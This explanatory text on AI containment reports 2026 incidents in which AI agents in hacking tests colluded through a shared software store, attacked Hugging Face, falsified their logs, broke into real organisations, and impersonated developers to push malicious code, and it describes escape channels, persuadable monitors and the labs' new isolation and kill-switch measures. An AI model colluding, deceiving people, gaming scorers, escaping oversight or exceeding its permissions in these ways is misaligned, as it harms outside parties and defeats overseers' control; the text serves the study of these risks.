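A much larger failure happened at OpenAI that month. On 8 July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, cut off from the internet, and break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way.

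Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They all got their software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave notes there for one another, which Lampson would have called a storage channel. By that evening, they were using the store as a message board.

Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and by 11 July they were running their own commands on its servers.

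The agents were trying to get passing scores, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as answers. But they wrongly assumed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code obtained in a forbidden way. They attacked Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, this seems to have been a stronger motive than stealing answers.

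Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research into cheating would help all of them and they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain some of this.

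The 2017 guidelines predicted that an AI would interfere with its own tests because a good score helps with almost any goal. These agents did interfere, though they seem to have wanted the score for its own sake. Two of the seven properties on Babcock's list also failed. Test isolation failed when agents on separate tasks began to share notes, and accurate logging failed when agents learned to falsify the record of their own actions. Investigators found such falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, though all the falsifications they found were small trials.

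The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The other 95 per cent ran on an unreleased research model that they could not question. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than their account of the agents' motives.

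OpenAI had an early warning. The software store became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security response the next day, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Three days later, agents were using the same store as a message board. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and in August it announced that it had halted part of the training of its newest model for two weeks.

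### Tests with an open connection

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs led to break-ins at three real organisations. In these tests, called "capture the flag", a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told that the whole environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

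In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. An unreleased model broke into a third company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

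In each case the channel was a network link that people had left open by mistake. These failures are weak evidence of how well a sealed box would hold, but they show that two careful organisations can each believe a box is sealed when it isn't. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has also disclosed cases of its models reaching real organisations during tests.

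In July, Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models, because the models had been told that nothing was real. On 9 September, it withdrew much of that defence. It now saw "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that it is on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript while changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made little difference, and Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The unreleased model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

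In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

Anthropic's first search had also missed a fourth case, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

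### The attempt on a software maintainer

In July, AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and one agent used it to pressure a person. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved such actions.

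In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, and its maintainers decide whether to accept it. The model researched the maintainers, opened a GitHub account and submitted its change. According to SecurityBrief UK, when the maintainer didn't accept it, the model opened a second account, posed as an independent developer and publicly endorsed its own submission. After another rejection, it said the malicious code was an accident, made superficial changes, submitted it again and began emailing people. According to AISI, when somebody challenged it in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

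The attempt failed because the maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to get them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code. One member of the public suspected the code was harmful and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

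The institute had no monitor designed to watch the test while it ran. It discovered the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute had searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

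The model had no instructions to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its intended limits. That probably encouraged them to look outside those limits, but some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve it. AISI could not establish when the model understood it was dealing with real people.

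One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the notes and reused the first agent's accounts. Restoring each agent to a clean state would not have prevented this, because the notes were on the public internet.

AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox, since the agents were allowed to use the connection. By Yampolskiy's definition the model still escaped, because its permission to download tools didn't cover using the connection to deceive a maintainer with invented people.

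The maintainer was not the model's gatekeeper and could not have given it more access to anything at AISI. The attempt was most like the case, among the four ways an AI might use people, where somebody installs an AI's harmful design without knowing what it does. The maintainer also had defences that a gatekeeper lacks under Yudkowsky's rules. A maintainer can inspect the code, ignore a message or take a week to answer, and loses almost nothing by refusing a stranger. One refusal under those conditions is weak evidence about how often people would refuse, and the model could have tried the same thing on thousands of other projects.

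### Two smaller cases in the autumn

On 20 September, during a training task that involved searching, an OpenAI research model sent a question to an outside chatbot through a covert channel, a network service provided for another purpose. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch had failed.

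The escape was a question to a chatbot, which is about as harmless as an escape can be. OpenAI still stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers cases the company considered much less severe than the summer's break-ins. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The channel was web access that Anthropic had provided, but Claude went beyond what the company or the websites allowed.

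The company found that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. It notified each government agency involved but did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to.

### Why so little of it was persuasion

In the 2026 cases, the models used network links, shared storage and services meant for other purposes, most of which appeared in the lists of channels from 2016 and 2017. The boxes were often weak, and no model in these cases got past the people in charge of it by persuading them. Vinge and Bostrom had imagined an AI leaving a strong box by persuading the people outside.

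One explanation is that the classic argument overrated persuasion. Models of this generation can change opinions better than champion debaters, and Mythos 5 was willing to lie and impersonate people, but it still failed against a maintainer who followed ordinary good practice. This fits Ernest Davis's objection that power need not grow in proportion to intelligence, especially when the other person can check the facts and doesn't have to reply.

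The other explanation is that the models didn't need to persuade anyone, because they could reach the internet by technical means. Most of the agents also had nobody to persuade, since OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them at once without a person talking to each one. The largest cases also came from hacking tests, in which the developers had asked for technical attacks and removed the usual safeguards, so the agents mostly used technical attacks.

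The second explanation fits the record better. If no gatekeeper was listening, the absence of persuasion is almost no evidence of whether a gatekeeper would have held out. The AISI case supports the second explanation, because the model turned to deceiving people when it reached a step that only a person could approve. As developers close the technical paths, more of the remaining steps will need a person's approval, so attempts at persuasion should become more common. It is unclear whether they will succeed, though the only well-documented attempt so far failed.

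In 2026, some AI systems were persuaded by other AI systems. On the message board at OpenAI, some agents tried to recruit others that had little of their working budget left, pressing them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks. A number agreed. AI monitors can read far more than any human gatekeeper, but Anthropic found that a new one, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, was also open to persuasion. When the company tested it on the old transcripts, it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's insistence that everything was simulated convinced the monitor too.

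The record probably undercounts cases in which models influenced people. Break-ins leave traces in network traffic, and Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts began by looking for signs of internet access. That method would miss a model that slanted its advice to a researcher. The researcher might not notice either, since few of the specialists in Anthropic's coin-toss study mentioned the agent that had swayed their choices.

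### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), had already described closer monitoring, stronger test environments and requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. AISI stopped giving agents open internet access by default in its hacking tests. It now requires a reason for each connection and is building monitors that can block an action during a test.

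OpenAI made the largest changes. On 23 October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let its most capable models reach the internet during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, describes an offline replacement and how the company tested it by having its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

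OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed training. Babcock and his colleagues had warned that people's failure to break a container doesn't show what a more intelligent system could do. Testing with AI agents partly addresses that concern, since the agents are as capable as any system the company has. But a more capable successor might still find a path they missed, and the company has to trust the agents to report everything they find.

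OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, sets out the full policy and divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release. During research, 日本時事新聞 explains, the model works behind three layers of isolation: a sandbox, a virtual machine, and a boundary between the whole group of computers and the internet. OpenAI also monitors everything the model produces. The company says it takes these precautions because, at the current state of research, it can't rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm.

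The system that stops a model also changed after September. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch, covering all research work, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the switch breaks down.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the model. In the September case, detection and the start of human review took up to 18 minutes, so even an immediate decision could have left the model running for almost 19 minutes. That is a large improvement on more than two and a half hours, and it could be enough to stop a program before it finishes copying a large file or working its way through a network. It offers less protection against a message. The AI in the debating experiments wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, a rate of more than 10,000 words in 35 seconds. OpenAI therefore also has monitors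 that stop work automatically when they detect a model reaching the internet.

These measures require 20 per cent more computing during development, according to eWeek. That is well within what the 2017 guidelines called medium containment, where the total cost stays within the same order of magnitude. Babcock and his colleagues had doubted that companies in a race would accept much more than that. OpenAI adopted these measures only after an attack on another company, and its competitors do not all face the same requirement.

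### Models in use

Even the strictest of these rules cover only part of a model's development and use. OpenAI ends isolation before public release, when employees start using the model for real work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, a step that OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. From then on, the company relies mainly on the model's training, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring.

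Released models are even further from the classic box, which is meant to limit an AI to a few chosen channels. More than a billion people use AI, and many of the systems they use can browse the web, run programs or send messages for them. More channels make a product more useful to its users. Boxing is therefore now a better description of how companies train and test their most capable models than of how people use them.

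People outside the box still act as gatekeepers, though their decisions are smaller. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause a session that looks suspicious, and the user then decides whether to let it continue. By default, the company also requires staff who use its coding agent to run it with a system that refers risky actions back to them. In both cases, a person reads an AI's account of what it proposes to do and can approve it. Unlike the gatekeepers in the role-play games, these people usually have work to finish and want the AI to succeed.
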